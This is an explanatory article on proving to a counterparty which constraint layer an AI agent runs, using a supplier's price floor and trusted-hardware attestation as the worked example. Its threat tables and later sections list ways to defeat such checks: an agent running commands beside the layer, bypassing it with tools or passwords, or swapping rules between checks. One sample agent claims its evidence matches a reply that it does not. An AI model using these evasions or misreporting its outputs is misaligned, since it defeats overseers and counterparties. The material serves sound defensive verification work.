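# Proving to a counterparty which constraint layer an AI agent is running

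## What a constraint layer is and why another party would want proof of it

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that acts for someone by sending messages, calling other programs, placing orders and signing agreements. A constraint layer is code between the agent and the outside world that allows, changes or blocks the messages and actions the agent proposes. The operator runs the agent and makes promises about its constraint layer. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent at the other end. The operator can inspect its own servers to see which layer is running, but the counterparty sees only the messages that come out, which look the same whether or not a layer checked them.

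Operators install constraint layers because written instructions do not bind a language model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that an agent may make a mistake, be redirected by a malicious email or web page, or favour the company that supplies it over the client who hired it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar "oversight layer", which has a monitor that detects when someone should step in and an interface through which a person or a trusted program can reject the agent's action. In a constraint layer, the code decides whether to reject the action, so no person needs to be present.

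The simplest constraint layer is a rule, such as a few lines of code that stop an outgoing quote if the unit price is below 100 dollars. Anyone who can read the code can work out what it will do with any message. Other limits, such as a ban on abusive or dangerous content, can't be reduced to a formula, so the layer uses a filter model, a neural network that judges each output. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3, an openly available model with eight billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe. On examples from ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, the model caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. A counterparty therefore learns much less from proof that this model checked every message than from proof that the price rule did.

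A constraint layer can combine plain rules with judgments made by a model. In the worked example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The rating comes from a model and a prompt that both sides fixed at signing. When the agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays a commission, the layer rejects the booking because no qualifying rating exists. Both parties verify the running software before they sign, so who owns the machine does not matter to them.

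### The supplier's price floor

Most cases are less straightforward than the travel contract, because the layer runs on the operator's own servers and the counterparty has to decide how far to trust the operator's claim about it. For example, a machine parts supplier's agent might tell a buyer that a rule in its constraint layer blocks it from quoting any customer less than 100 dollars a unit until the end of the month.

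Suppose that a part costs the supplier 70 dollars to make and is worth 130 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. A buyer who believes in the floor pays 100 rather than go without. A buyer who does not believe in it offers 80 and waits, knowing that if the rule does not exist, the supplier will eventually prefer a profit of 10 dollars a unit to none. The buyer also knows that a supplier without any such rule would send exactly the same message, since it loses nothing by sending it. So the message alone gives the buyer almost no reason to raise the offer.

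The buyer may also want the price floor. A distributor who pays 100 dollars for parts and resells them would be glad to know that no rival will get them for 85 next week. The supplier's statement then works as a promise, and it is harder to check because the buyer sees only its own quotes.

Jin and colleagues set out to counter a negligent or malicious developer who skips the advertised check or runs an altered version of it. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while others suspect them of running a different one.

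### Binding oneself, visibly

A supplier might want its own agent to be unable to cut a price because the advantage in a negotiation can go to the side that has given up its freedom to concede. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic version of this argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who would like to pay only 16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than 21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller can take 16,000 or keep the house.

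The bet works only if the buyer cannot get out of it and the seller can see that. The supplier's bare statement meets neither condition. Schelling called the device a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. A supplier who installs the floor but cannot show it loses sales at 90 dollars and gains nothing from customers who assume its agent is bluffing. Honest operators therefore have at least as much reason to want proof as suspicious buyers do.

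Schelling also discussed negotiating through an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change and are visible to the opposite party. A constraint layer is a modern version of this. He mentioned trucks with the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", which is meant to show robbers that threatening the driver is pointless. But a truck with an ordinary lock can carry the same sign. The supplier is in a weaker position than the truck driver because it controls the constraint layer and can edit the rule, switch it off, or send a cheap quote from another program without the rule.

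The seller could still get around the bet on the house by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling concluded that contracts of this kind often just move the negotiation to the third party. A counterparty relying on a constraint layer has the same reason to ask who can still change it and what it would take to persuade them.

### Programs that condition on each other's code

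Schelling's bargainers had to rely on bets, reputations and boards of directors. With software, one side can in principle read the other side's strategy directly. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out the consequences using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so rational players both defect and get 1 each.

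Tennenholtz let the players submit programs instead of moves, and let each program read the other's text. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium in which both cooperate. In other games too, programs of this type can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

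The supplier's case is similar. A buyer's agent could follow the policy "if the supplier's layer is the published price-floor rule, pay 100; otherwise offer 80". This rewards the supplier for installing the rule, but it depends entirely on which layer the supplier's computer is running. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared machine receives both programs, compares them and runs them, so the programs it compares are certain to be the ones it runs. Two firms with their own servers have no such machine. A player who could display the cooperative program and run a different one would collect 4 every time, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

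Checking that two programs have identical text is also a crude test. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls equilibria that depend on it extremely fragile, since two slightly different versions of the same cooperative program will defect on each other. Later theorists wrote programs that reason about an opponent's behaviour instead. One of these, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a formal proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The buyer likewise needs to know both which file runs on the supplier's server and what that file does, because the first is of little use without the second.

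In practice, a counterparty usually has only partial knowledge of the other side's program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in what an equilibrium could sustain and in what emerged when successful programs spread through a population. The paper does not present this as good news, because mutual cooperation in its set-up represents collusion between AI agents that humans wanted to check on one another. The price floor carries a similar risk, since two competing suppliers who can prove their floors to each other can form a price cartel without needing trust. Schelling noted that cartels are held back partly because their members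 cannot make enforceable promises when the law will not enforce price agreements.

### Hardware and cryptography as commitment devices

Researchers on cooperation between AI systems study these ideas as commitment devices, arrangements that compel someone to keep a commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates "soft" devices, which change the incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove the option altogether. A fine for every quote below 100 dollars would be soft, while a layer that blocks all such quotes would be hard. The paper also lists cryptographic protocols and trusted hardware among the tools that let people delegate conditional commitments to machines without a central authority to enforce them.

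*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to such schemes when real money is at stake. Many methods for training cooperative agents assume that each agent can see its opponent's parameters. Outside the laboratory, this would require proof that the opponent runs the parameters it reports. Firms that do not want to expose their models may pay a mediator to vouch for them, but the mediator can then take a bribe to misreport, and no single agent could prove the cheating. The paper describes two remedies, which are building the proof into the computation with cryptography and monitoring for breaches and punishing them. Punishment was more common in 2023 because the cryptography was expensive, but it works badly where a single breach can earn more than the penalty costs. For example, a supplier that secretly sells one very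 large order at 90 dollars might still profit after paying the fine.

Trusted hardware also lets agents make promises that people cannot credibly make. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) examines one of these, the promise to forget. A buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but after inspecting it has no need to pay. If the buyer's agent runs inside hardware that provably erases what it saw unless the purchase goes through, the seller can let the agent inspect the information before being paid.

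The power to commit can also be used for harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which is more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files upon payment. Similarly, an agent that can prove it will carry out a threat can extort more effectively than one that can only say it will. Honest commitments can also go wrong. If the market price of the parts collapses in the middle of the month, a supplier with an unbreakable floor sells nothing until the month is over. If the buyer's agent has an equally unbreakable ceiling of 95 dollars, the two cannot trade, although any price from 70 to 130 would have suited both. Schelling described this kind of stalemate, in which two bargainers each post a binding letter before the other's arrives.

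### The tools in ordinary words

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. It serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 procedure produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing "100" to "99" in the price rule gives an entirely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a buyer who knows the hash of the correct rule can check whether a file is an exact copy of that rule by comparing hashes.

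To sign messages digitally, a signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the message is true or whose key signed it. A certificate identifies the key's owner with a signed statement, such as "this public key belongs to this device". Another key signs the certificate, a third key may vouch for that one, and the certificate chain ends at a root key that the checker already trusts, such as one published by a chip maker or cloud company.

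A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A supplier can attach a long random number to a price and publish the hash of the two together. Later it can reveal both, and anyone can confirm that the price has not changed. Without the random number, a buyer could hash every plausible price and see which one matched. The hash fixes the recorded price but does not oblige the supplier to charge it, so this is not a commitment in Schelling's sense.

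A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everyone else on the machine, including the machine's owner. It keeps the program's data encrypted in memory, and according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* the protection should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system. A TEE can also hash the code the owner loads into it and send out a signed statement of the result, which is called remote attestation. The supplier would put the price rule inside the TEE, and the buyer would compare the hash in the statement with the one it expected. The buyer then trusts the hardware maker instead of the supplier, and researchers have broken into TEEs before.

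A zero-knowledge proof does not need trusted hardware. It is a file that anyone can check to confirm that a stated computation gave a stated result, without learning anything else about the private inputs. If the supplier published a cryptographic commitment to each quote it sends, it could prove to the buyer that every committed price is at least 100 dollars without disclosing what any other customer pays. The proof would not show that the supplier had published a commitment for every quote. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching proofs of this kind to an agent's actions, so that the recipient can check the actions against an agreed policy without trusting the agent or repeating its work. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the original task, which matters little for a price comparison but a great deal for a filter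 model. Verifiable computation is the broader term for any method that lets one party check another's computation without taking its word.

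## State exactly what has to be proved

The supplier's promise that a rule stops its agent from quoting below 100 dollars is too vague to prove, because the supplier has not said which version of the rule it means, which messages count as quotes, or who keeps the records that would settle a dispute. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. An auditor can test a narrower version of this claim, which covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March, under version 3 of a named policy.

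The supplier could rewrite its promise in the same way, to say that from 1 to 31 March, every price offer the sales agent sends by email or through the ordering website passes through version 3 of the price-floor rule. The list of channels matters as much as the rule, because the promise would still be true if a salesperson offered 85 dollars over the phone or the accounts department took 20 dollars off the invoice.

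Even careful engineers can get such lists wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks what agents do, and withdraws an earlier claim that the system checked all 123 paths from an agent to the rest of the system. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43. The paper keeps a narrower claim, that the system checks every call to two named groups of functions.

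### Four claims in one sentence

"Constraint layer L mediates every output" contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence. No published standard divides it this way. The division combines distinctions that several works draw separately.

L can be any gate, as defined in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026). A gate takes the agent's past actions, its proposed action and any scores from a filter model, and returns "allow", "block" or a replacement before the action takes effect. Let H be a hash function and h = H(L) the hash of L's code and settings. Let C be the list of channels and T the period from t₀ to t₁. Sent(C, T) is the set of messages sent on C during T, whether or not the counterparty sees them.

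| Claim | Formal statement | For the price floor |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, Id(t) | The program P running at time t satisfies H(P) = h | At noon on 5 March the supplier's server is running version 3 of the rule |
| Binding, Bind(m) | Some run of a program P with H(P) = h released message m | This quote for 100 dollars came out of version 3 |
| Coverage, Cov(C, T) | Bind(m) holds for every m in Sent(C, T) | Every quote to every customer in March came out of version 3 |
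| Duration, Dur(t) | For a check at time t in T, Bind(m) holds for every m in Sent(C, (t, t₁]) | A buyer who checks on 5 March can rely on the floor until 31 March |

Proof of identity covers only what was hashed. Suppose the supplier's code blocks any quote below a number that it reads from a settings file. If h covers the code but not the file, the supplier can change the number from 100 to 0 and the hash will still match. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) addresses this problem in gateways, services that pass a customer's request on to one of several AI companies. The permitted companies and prices change too often to build into the hash, so in this design the program signs a record after each request that includes hashes of the policies it applied.

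The evidence must also tie the reply to the request it answers. Jin and colleagues write the intended output as r = g(x, A), where x is the user's request, A is the developer's private agent and g is the guardrail, their word for a constraint layer. Their evidence contains a hash of x and r together. If the hash covered only r, a supplier could present a genuine reply such as "Yes, we accept your offer" as the answer to a different offer.

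Proving which rule is running (identity) does not prove that the agent's messages pass through it (binding). The supplier could run an exact copy of the rule on its server, show the hash to anyone who asks, and send its quotes from another program.

### Why identity and binding say nothing about coverage

Suppose the buyer has seen forty quotes and checked valid evidence for each. Call the set of quotes E. Binding establishes that every message in E came out of L, but coverage requires this of every message in Sent(C, T). Adding messages to E does not establish coverage unless the buyer also knows that no message in Sent(C, T) is missing from E.

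Zhao proves a general version of this point about logs. A checking procedure is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. In one possible history of March, the supplier sends forty quotes, all through the rule. In another, it sends the same forty and also quotes 85 dollars to a rival from a laptop that has never run the rule. The buyer holds the same evidence in both cases, so any procedure that relies on that evidence must return the same answer. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only sound answer is "undecidable".

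Zhao's theorem concerns records that the audited party writes about itself. Extending it to evidence signed by trusted hardware is an inference, but the same argument works because forty signed statements about forty quotes do not change when someone sends a forty-first. Signatures and hash chains, in which each log entry contains a hash of the one before, can expose later changes to entries but cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote. The argument fails only if the extra quote must leave a trace outside the supplier's control, for instance because every message has to pass through one guarded exit.

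A test from *Hearsay* (2026) that Zhao cites supports this. Researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Hearsay* also examined sixteen deployed agent frameworks and found that in every one, the software running the agent was the only writer of the record.

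Designers of evidence schemes acknowledge the gap. Wang and Tian prove that a client will almost never accept a result that the measured program did not issue for that request, but they disclaim "log completeness". Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent contacts should sign receipts and publish them in encrypted form, so that the agent's owner does not have to trust the company running the agent. But if the public log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. An empty log is also ambiguous, since the agent may have done nothing or may have used services that issue no receipts.

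*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems in which an agent needs a signed permit for each risky action. The protocol sets the rule that a permit must be valid, but whether every route to the action requires a permit depends on how the system is installed. An agent may find an administrative interface or a second password that bypasses the requirement.

Disproving coverage is much easier. If the rival shows the buyer an authentic March email in which the sales agent offered 85 dollars, that disproves the claim, however many other quotes went through the rule, because version 3 would never have released that email. But the rival likes its price, so it has little reason to show the email to anyone.

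### How long a check stays true

A buyer who checks the supplier's server on 5 March learns only its state at the time of the check. That state may change immediately after the server produces its evidence, according to *RFC 9334* (2023), the general design for remote attestation from the IETF, an internet standards body. The buyer can insist on recent evidence, but the state could still have changed since the evidence was produced.

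The gap also exists between two checks. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) studies this "time of check to time of use" problem in small devices such as sensors that measure energy use. An attacker can install software that reports false readings, then put the original back just before the next scheduled check. A supplier could likewise remove its price rule on 6 March and restore it on 11 March, in time for a check on 12 March.

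Their remedy is a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed and includes that time in the evidence, so the checker learns how long the current program has been there. On 12 March the buyer would see that the memory had changed the day before, and could ask why. The evidence covers only the time up to the check, and the program could still be changed on 13 March.

Duration is harder to prove than coverage of a period that has already ended. On 31 March, the buyer wants to know whether the supplier sent any quotes outside the rule. On 5 March, most of those quotes have not been sent, so there are no records of them to check. The buyer needs a reason to believe that the supplier cannot change the layer before the end of the month, or at least cannot change it unnoticed. Preventing all changes would also prevent the supplier from fixing bugs in the layer.

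### When the counterparty can run the layer itself

Evidence costs money to produce and effort to check, and sometimes the counterparty does not need it. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (2015), survey ways for one computer to check another's work. They ask that a method either take the checker less effort than repeating the work or handle work the checker could not do at all, such as a computation on the other side's private data.

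Many constraint layers fail both tests. If L is public, deterministic (the same input always gives the same answer), and depends only on the message m, binding adds nothing, because the counterparty can run L on m itself. If L allows m, then m has every property L checks for, whether or not the operator ran L. If L blocks m, the counterparty can refuse m, whatever evidence came with it.

The argument changes slightly for layers that rewrite messages instead of blocking them, such as a rule that raises any quote below 100 dollars to 100 dollars. The counterparty applies L to the message it received and checks that the message doesn't change. This works as long as L never alters its own output, which is true of the price rule.

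The choice between repeating the check and relying on evidence is closer when the check is a filter model. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 took about 420 milliseconds to judge an exchange through an outside service, while a user could check the hardware's signed statement in about 5 milliseconds. Evidence can save work, although half a second is a short wait for a person reading one reply. Repeating the check is also less conclusive if the same model gives slightly different scores on different machines.

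The method fails completely for three kinds of layer, because the counterparty lacks something that L used. One kind depends on private state. Ray gives the example of a payments assistant that must not send any recipient more than a fixed sum per day. Before each transfer, the gate adds the new amount to what the assistant has already sent that recipient that day and compares the total with the cap. A single payment of 400 dollars does not show whether the total is within the cap. A recipient could add up its own payments, but it could not calculate the total if the cap applied to all recipients together. Similarly, if the supplier's rule said "never quote less than 10% above cost", the buyer could not check it without knowing the cost.

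Another kind of layer, such as the one Jin and colleagues describe, also moderates the steps an agent takes before it replies, but the user sees only the final response. A travel-booking agent's message that "your hotel is booked" may pass every check even if the agent sent the client's passport number to an advertiser before replying.

The remaining kind makes a promise about messages to other people, which makes the supplier's case difficult. The price rule is public, deterministic and depends only on the quote, so any buyer can see that 100 is not less than 100. A signed statement proving that a quote passed through the rule therefore gives the buyer no new information about that quote.

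The proof a buyer still needs depends on why it cares about the floor. A buyer thinking of offering 80 dollars and waiting wants to know whether a lower quote could still arrive. It cannot run the rule on a message that does not exist yet, so it needs proof of duration, at least for its own channel. It could instead wait until the end of the month to find out, but by then it might have gone weeks without parts. A distributor that fears a rival will pay 85 dollars needs proof that covers quotes to everybody else, including those in the rest of the month.

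For some rules, binding depends on coverage. Suppose the supplier promises each customer the lowest price that any customer has received that month. Its layer compares each new quote with the earlier ones. The buyer cannot see those quotes to repeat the check, so evidence that the layer ran is useful. But the layer can compare only quotes that passed through it. If the supplier sent another customer a cheaper quote from the laptop, bypassing the layer, the correct code could run as intended and still approve a price that breaks the promise.

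### Who might cheat, and what each controls

A careless operator controls the whole system but is not trying to deceive anyone. It may install last month's version of the rule or forget that an old script still sends quotes by email. Its statements are sincere but can be wrong. An automatic comparison of hashes would catch the wrong version.

A dishonest operator that owns the machine is much more dangerous, because it controls the operating system, the network connection, the stored records and which messages go through the layer. Wang and Tian assume an opponent who can delay, drop, replay or substitute messages and start extra copies of the approved program, but they exclude physical attacks on the processor. A supplier with a server in its own building could attempt those too, and the IETF document warns that attestation often depends on the device's owner being unable to extract the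 signing keys.

The dishonest operator may also have accomplices. Figuera's scheme relies on at least one of the services the agent contacts being honest, because a service that colludes with the operator can sign false receipts. In the supplier's case, the customer with the secret discount is the obvious candidate to collude.

If the supplier rents its server, the cloud host owns the machine. Jin and colleagues trust the host, Amazon Web Services, to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. A host that broke this trust could vouch for a program that never ran. In a dispute over machine parts, most buyers would probably accept the risk, because Amazon has little to gain from helping the supplier. Buyers don't have that reassurance when the operator is itself the cloud company.

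The agent may also work against the layer, even when its operator is honest. It controls the messages it proposes, the tools it calls and any passwords it holds. If it can run commands next to the layer, it may be able to alter the layer. Jin and colleagues raise this danger because their hardware measures the constraint layer but not the private agent, which the operator loads afterwards. They suggest accepting only prompts and other text that cannot run as a program.

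These parties can also act together. A counterparty that trusts the operator only to be careful should still ask what the agent can reach, and one that suspects the operator should assume that the agent will do whatever the operator wants. For each claim and each party, the table lists a failure that good evidence would have to rule out. The entries are inferences from the definitions, applied to the price floor.

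| Claim | Careless operator | Dishonest operator who owns the machine | Cloud host | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Installs an old version of the rule | Reports the hash of the published rule and runs another | Signs a false measurement | Edits the rule or its settings |
| Binding | Sends a quote unchecked when the layer crashes | Attaches evidence for one quote to a different quote | Signs for a message that the layer never released | Runs commands beside the layer and has it release an unchecked message |
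| Coverage | Forgets a script that still sends quotes | Sends cheap quotes from a second machine | Helps to hide a second copy of the agent | Uses a tool or password that bypasses the layer |
| Duration | Removes the rule in a routine update | Swaps the rule out between checks | Restarts the server from an older copy | Changes the settings after the check |

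## Attest the constraint layer and bind each output to it

The supplier can prove that it is running version 3 of its price rule, and that the rule produced a particular quote, by running the rule inside a TEE and sending the TEE's signed statement with the quote. Jin and colleagues published a complete example, with code and measurements. In their notation, f is the program that goes into the TEE, m is the program's measurement (no longer a message, as it was earlier), x is the customer's request and r is the reply that the constraint layer releases.

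### Package the layer with everything that touches the reply

The price rule is a few lines of code, but f has to contain much more. A TEE isolates and hashes only what the operator loads into it, so any program that could alter a quote after the rule has approved it must be inside too.

Jin and colleagues used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for rented servers. Their f is a single image file containing a small Linux operating system, the supporting software, the constraint layer and a start-up script. The agent runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use tools and post messages on chat platforms. When the enclave starts, the script cuts off direct network access, sets up proxies, registers the constraint layer and launches the agent. It also starts a small server that forwards the agent's requests to a language model. OpenClaw has no other route to a model, so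 the layer can check the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs at that server. Jin and colleagues turned off streaming, in which a reply appears word by word, because a complete reply is easier to check.

The supplier's f would contain the price rule, the number 100, and the code that writes and sends the quote. AWS's developer guide *Cryptographic attestation* explains that the tool that builds the image also prints its hashes. One covers the whole image file, another the operating system's kernel and start-up files, and a third the applications. The supplier can publish these hashes with the source code before it sends any quotes.

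### Load it, measure it, then add the private agent

The TEE hashes the program as it loads. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how this works on AMD's server chips, where a separate security processor loads the program's initial memory one page at a time. After each page it updates a running hash D:

Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

The last value is m. Each D depends on the one before it, so changing a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order gives a different m.

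The calculation covers only what the operator loads at launch. On AMD's chips, this usually means the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up files and its start-up settings. Asad and colleagues warn that the calculation leaves out disks that the system opens later and code that it downloads. If the supplier kept its price rule on such a disk, the measurement would be valid whichever rule the machine was running. One remedy is to put a hash of the disk's contents among the start-up settings and have the operating system check every block it reads against that hash. Intel's chips also have four registers that can record what a program loads after launch, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of TEEs in public clouds. Phala, a company that sells access to AI models through TEEs, records a hash of its software's configuration in one of these registers.

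The operator loads the private agent, which Jin and colleagues call the secret input s, only after the TEE has finished measuring f. The supplier's agent might include the instruction "open at 130 and go down to 100 only for orders above 500 units". If this were part of f, the supplier would have to publish it for anyone else to reproduce m, and m would change with every edit to the instruction. Loading the agent later avoids both problems, but customers then know nothing about it, so f has to be safe with any agent the supplier might load.

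Operators often test in a debug mode that lets them watch the program run. AWS replaces the measurements with zeros in this mode, and AMD's report includes a debug flag. The supplier has to restart the TEE without debugging to produce evidence that a careful buyer would accept.

### Run the request and sign the result

When a request arrives, f runs the agent, applies the constraint layer and hashes the request together with the approved reply. It then calls the TEE for a signed report containing that hash. K is a signing key that belongs to the TEE platform, and neither f nor the operator is supposed to be able to read it.

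| Step | Formula | For the price floor |
|---|---|---|
| The TEE hashes the program | m = Hash(f) | The hash of the image that contains version 3 |
| The program runs the agent and applies the layer | r = f(x, s) | "100 dollars a unit" |
| The program hashes the request and reply | d = Hash(x, r) | A fingerprint of this question with this answer |
| The TEE signs both hashes | σ = (m, d, Sign_K(m, d)) | The report that goes out with the quote |

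The operator sends r, σ and the certificates for K. The customer already has x. If someone changes the reply in transit, its hash no longer matches d. If the supplier changes the rule, m no longer matches the published value.

The TEE signs any value of d the program supplies (64 bytes on AMD's chips) without checking where it came from. The report therefore proves that a program with hash m requested a signature on d. To conclude that the layer approved r, the buyer also needs the source code of f, which is public and shows that f hashes a reply only after the layer has approved it. A version of f that hashed any text the agent gave it would get equally valid signatures.

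If f joins x and r into one text, the request "Quote for lot 71" with the reply "100 dollars" produces the same string, and so the same hash, as "Quote for lot 7" with "1100 dollars". Hashing each part separately avoids this. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for firms that want to pool data without trusting each other, separately hashes the two values it puts in AMD's report. The two SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes each, so they exactly fill the 64 bytes available there.

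Hashes also depend on the exact bytes. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a standard receipt for replies from AI models. It hashes the request as the program received it and the reply as the program sent it, without reformatting either. An email program that rewraps long lines would break the match, so the supplier should attach the quote as a file. If the supplier's receipts might become public, f should also include a random number in each hash, as in a cryptographic commitment, and give that number only to the customer.

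### Whose key signs the report

The three main TEE types differ in what they isolate and who vouches for the signing key. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system but shares a physical server with others.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs inside | A virtual machine | A virtual machine | An image started from a rented Amazon server |
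| Measurement | One register set at launch and four that software can extend later | One hash set at launch | Separate hashes of the image and its parts |
| Where d goes | REPORTDATA field | REPORT_DATA field | user_data field |
| What signs | An Intel program on the same machine | A security processor on the chip | Amazon's Nitro system |
| Who certifies the key | Intel | AMD | Amazon |

On Intel's chips, a program called a quoting enclave signs the report with a key it creates. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that a second enclave, supplied by Intel, certifies this key, and the certificate chain leads back to Intel. AMD's processor derives its key from the firmware version and from secrets fused into the chip at the factory, so the same chip signs with a different key after a firmware update. AMD can also issue a key to a cloud company, so that the signature doesn't reveal which chip produced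 the report.

With Nitro, Amazon both owns the server and signs the report. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* tells customers to check the report's certificate chain against a root certificate that Amazon publishes. A supplier that keeps the server in its own building can't use Nitro, so the report has to come from Intel or AMD. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's protection is designed to work even if the software managing the server is hostile, but it still assumes that whoever holds the machine will not physically attack the chip or its memory.

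### An agent that reports its own hashes

Hashes alone do not make a report trustworthy. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations whose agents send each other requests. Before an agent's model runs, the code compares the model, one of the agent's tools and a hash of the agent's instructions with approved versions. This check stopped every attempt to swap the model or replace the instructions. Without it, 0% of the model swaps and 27% of the instruction replacements failed.

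Nguyen and Husain say that these checks are comparisons made in the same process, "not signed reports". They think a signature would add nothing, because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. That is reasonable for a firm guarding its own agents against tampering. But the parts buyer distrusts the supplier that calculates the hashes, and the supplier could delete the comparison and send the approved hash anyway.

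The software that Nguyen and Husain released goes further by having an agent's host send the other organisation a signed report of the model, tools and instructions. They acknowledge that this cannot catch a compromised host that reports false values. The host's signature shows who made the report, which a buyer worried about the supplier's honesty already knows. A counterparty that receives a "signed attestation" should therefore ask who holds the signing key, because an attestation signed with the operator's own key is no stronger than the operator's word.

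### What the Proof-of-Guardrail tests established

Jin and colleagues ran their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, on one Amazon server with GPT-5.1 as the agent's model. They tampered with the system in three ways.

| What they changed | Caught | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the constraint layer's code | 10 of 10 | m did not match |
| A random byte of the signed report | 100 of 100 | The signature was invalid |
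| The reply shown to the user | 100 of 100 | d did not match |

These tests show that the software compares hashes and checks signatures correctly. They provide little evidence of how well the system would resist someone determined to cheat, because a working hash function and signature scheme will catch the tested changes every time. For the same reason, repeating the tests adds almost no evidence.

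The trials did not test the ways a dishonest operator would probably cheat. The developer never sent replies from a second copy of the agent outside the TEE, presented an old report as a new one, or offered a genuine reply as the answer to a different question. The agent never ran commands inside the enclave to bypass the layer, or sent a message from its own script instead of through the language model. The trials did not include forged hardware reports either. Jin and colleagues warn that a developer could study the public filter and write prompts that get harmful text past it, but they did not test this.

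The demonstration on the messaging service Telegram leaves x out of d, so it would not have caught a genuine reply to a different question.

The sample conversation in the paper shows another weakness in the demonstration. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency and asks the agent to attest its answer. After "No", the reply on the screen continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", but the text in the evidence continues "Do not put the whole". The agent tells the user that the evidence contains the exact response above, but the visible message would produce a different hash from the text in the evidence.

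This happened because the agent decides when to request a report and writes the text that goes into it, and a language model can easily change the wording when it writes the same answer twice. Both versions went through the constraint layer, so the sample does not show an unchecked reply, but the evidence covers only the version the user did not see. In a price negotiation, a changed word could matter a great deal. The paper's general design avoids the problem by having f, not the agent, request a fresh report for each input. An operator should follow that design and have f hash the exact bytes it is about to send.

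### What it costs in time and money

Jin and colleagues timed two constraint layers. They ran Llama Guard 3 on the ToxicChat conversations and Loki on a set of factual questions called FacTool-KBQA. Loki picks out factual claims in a reply and searches the web to check them. In both cases the models ran on outside services, which the enclave called over the network.

| Task | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Increase |
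|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing a reply, ToxicChat | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing a reply, FacTool-KBQA | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |
| Producing the signed report | – | 98 ms | – |
| Checking the report | – | 5 ms | – |

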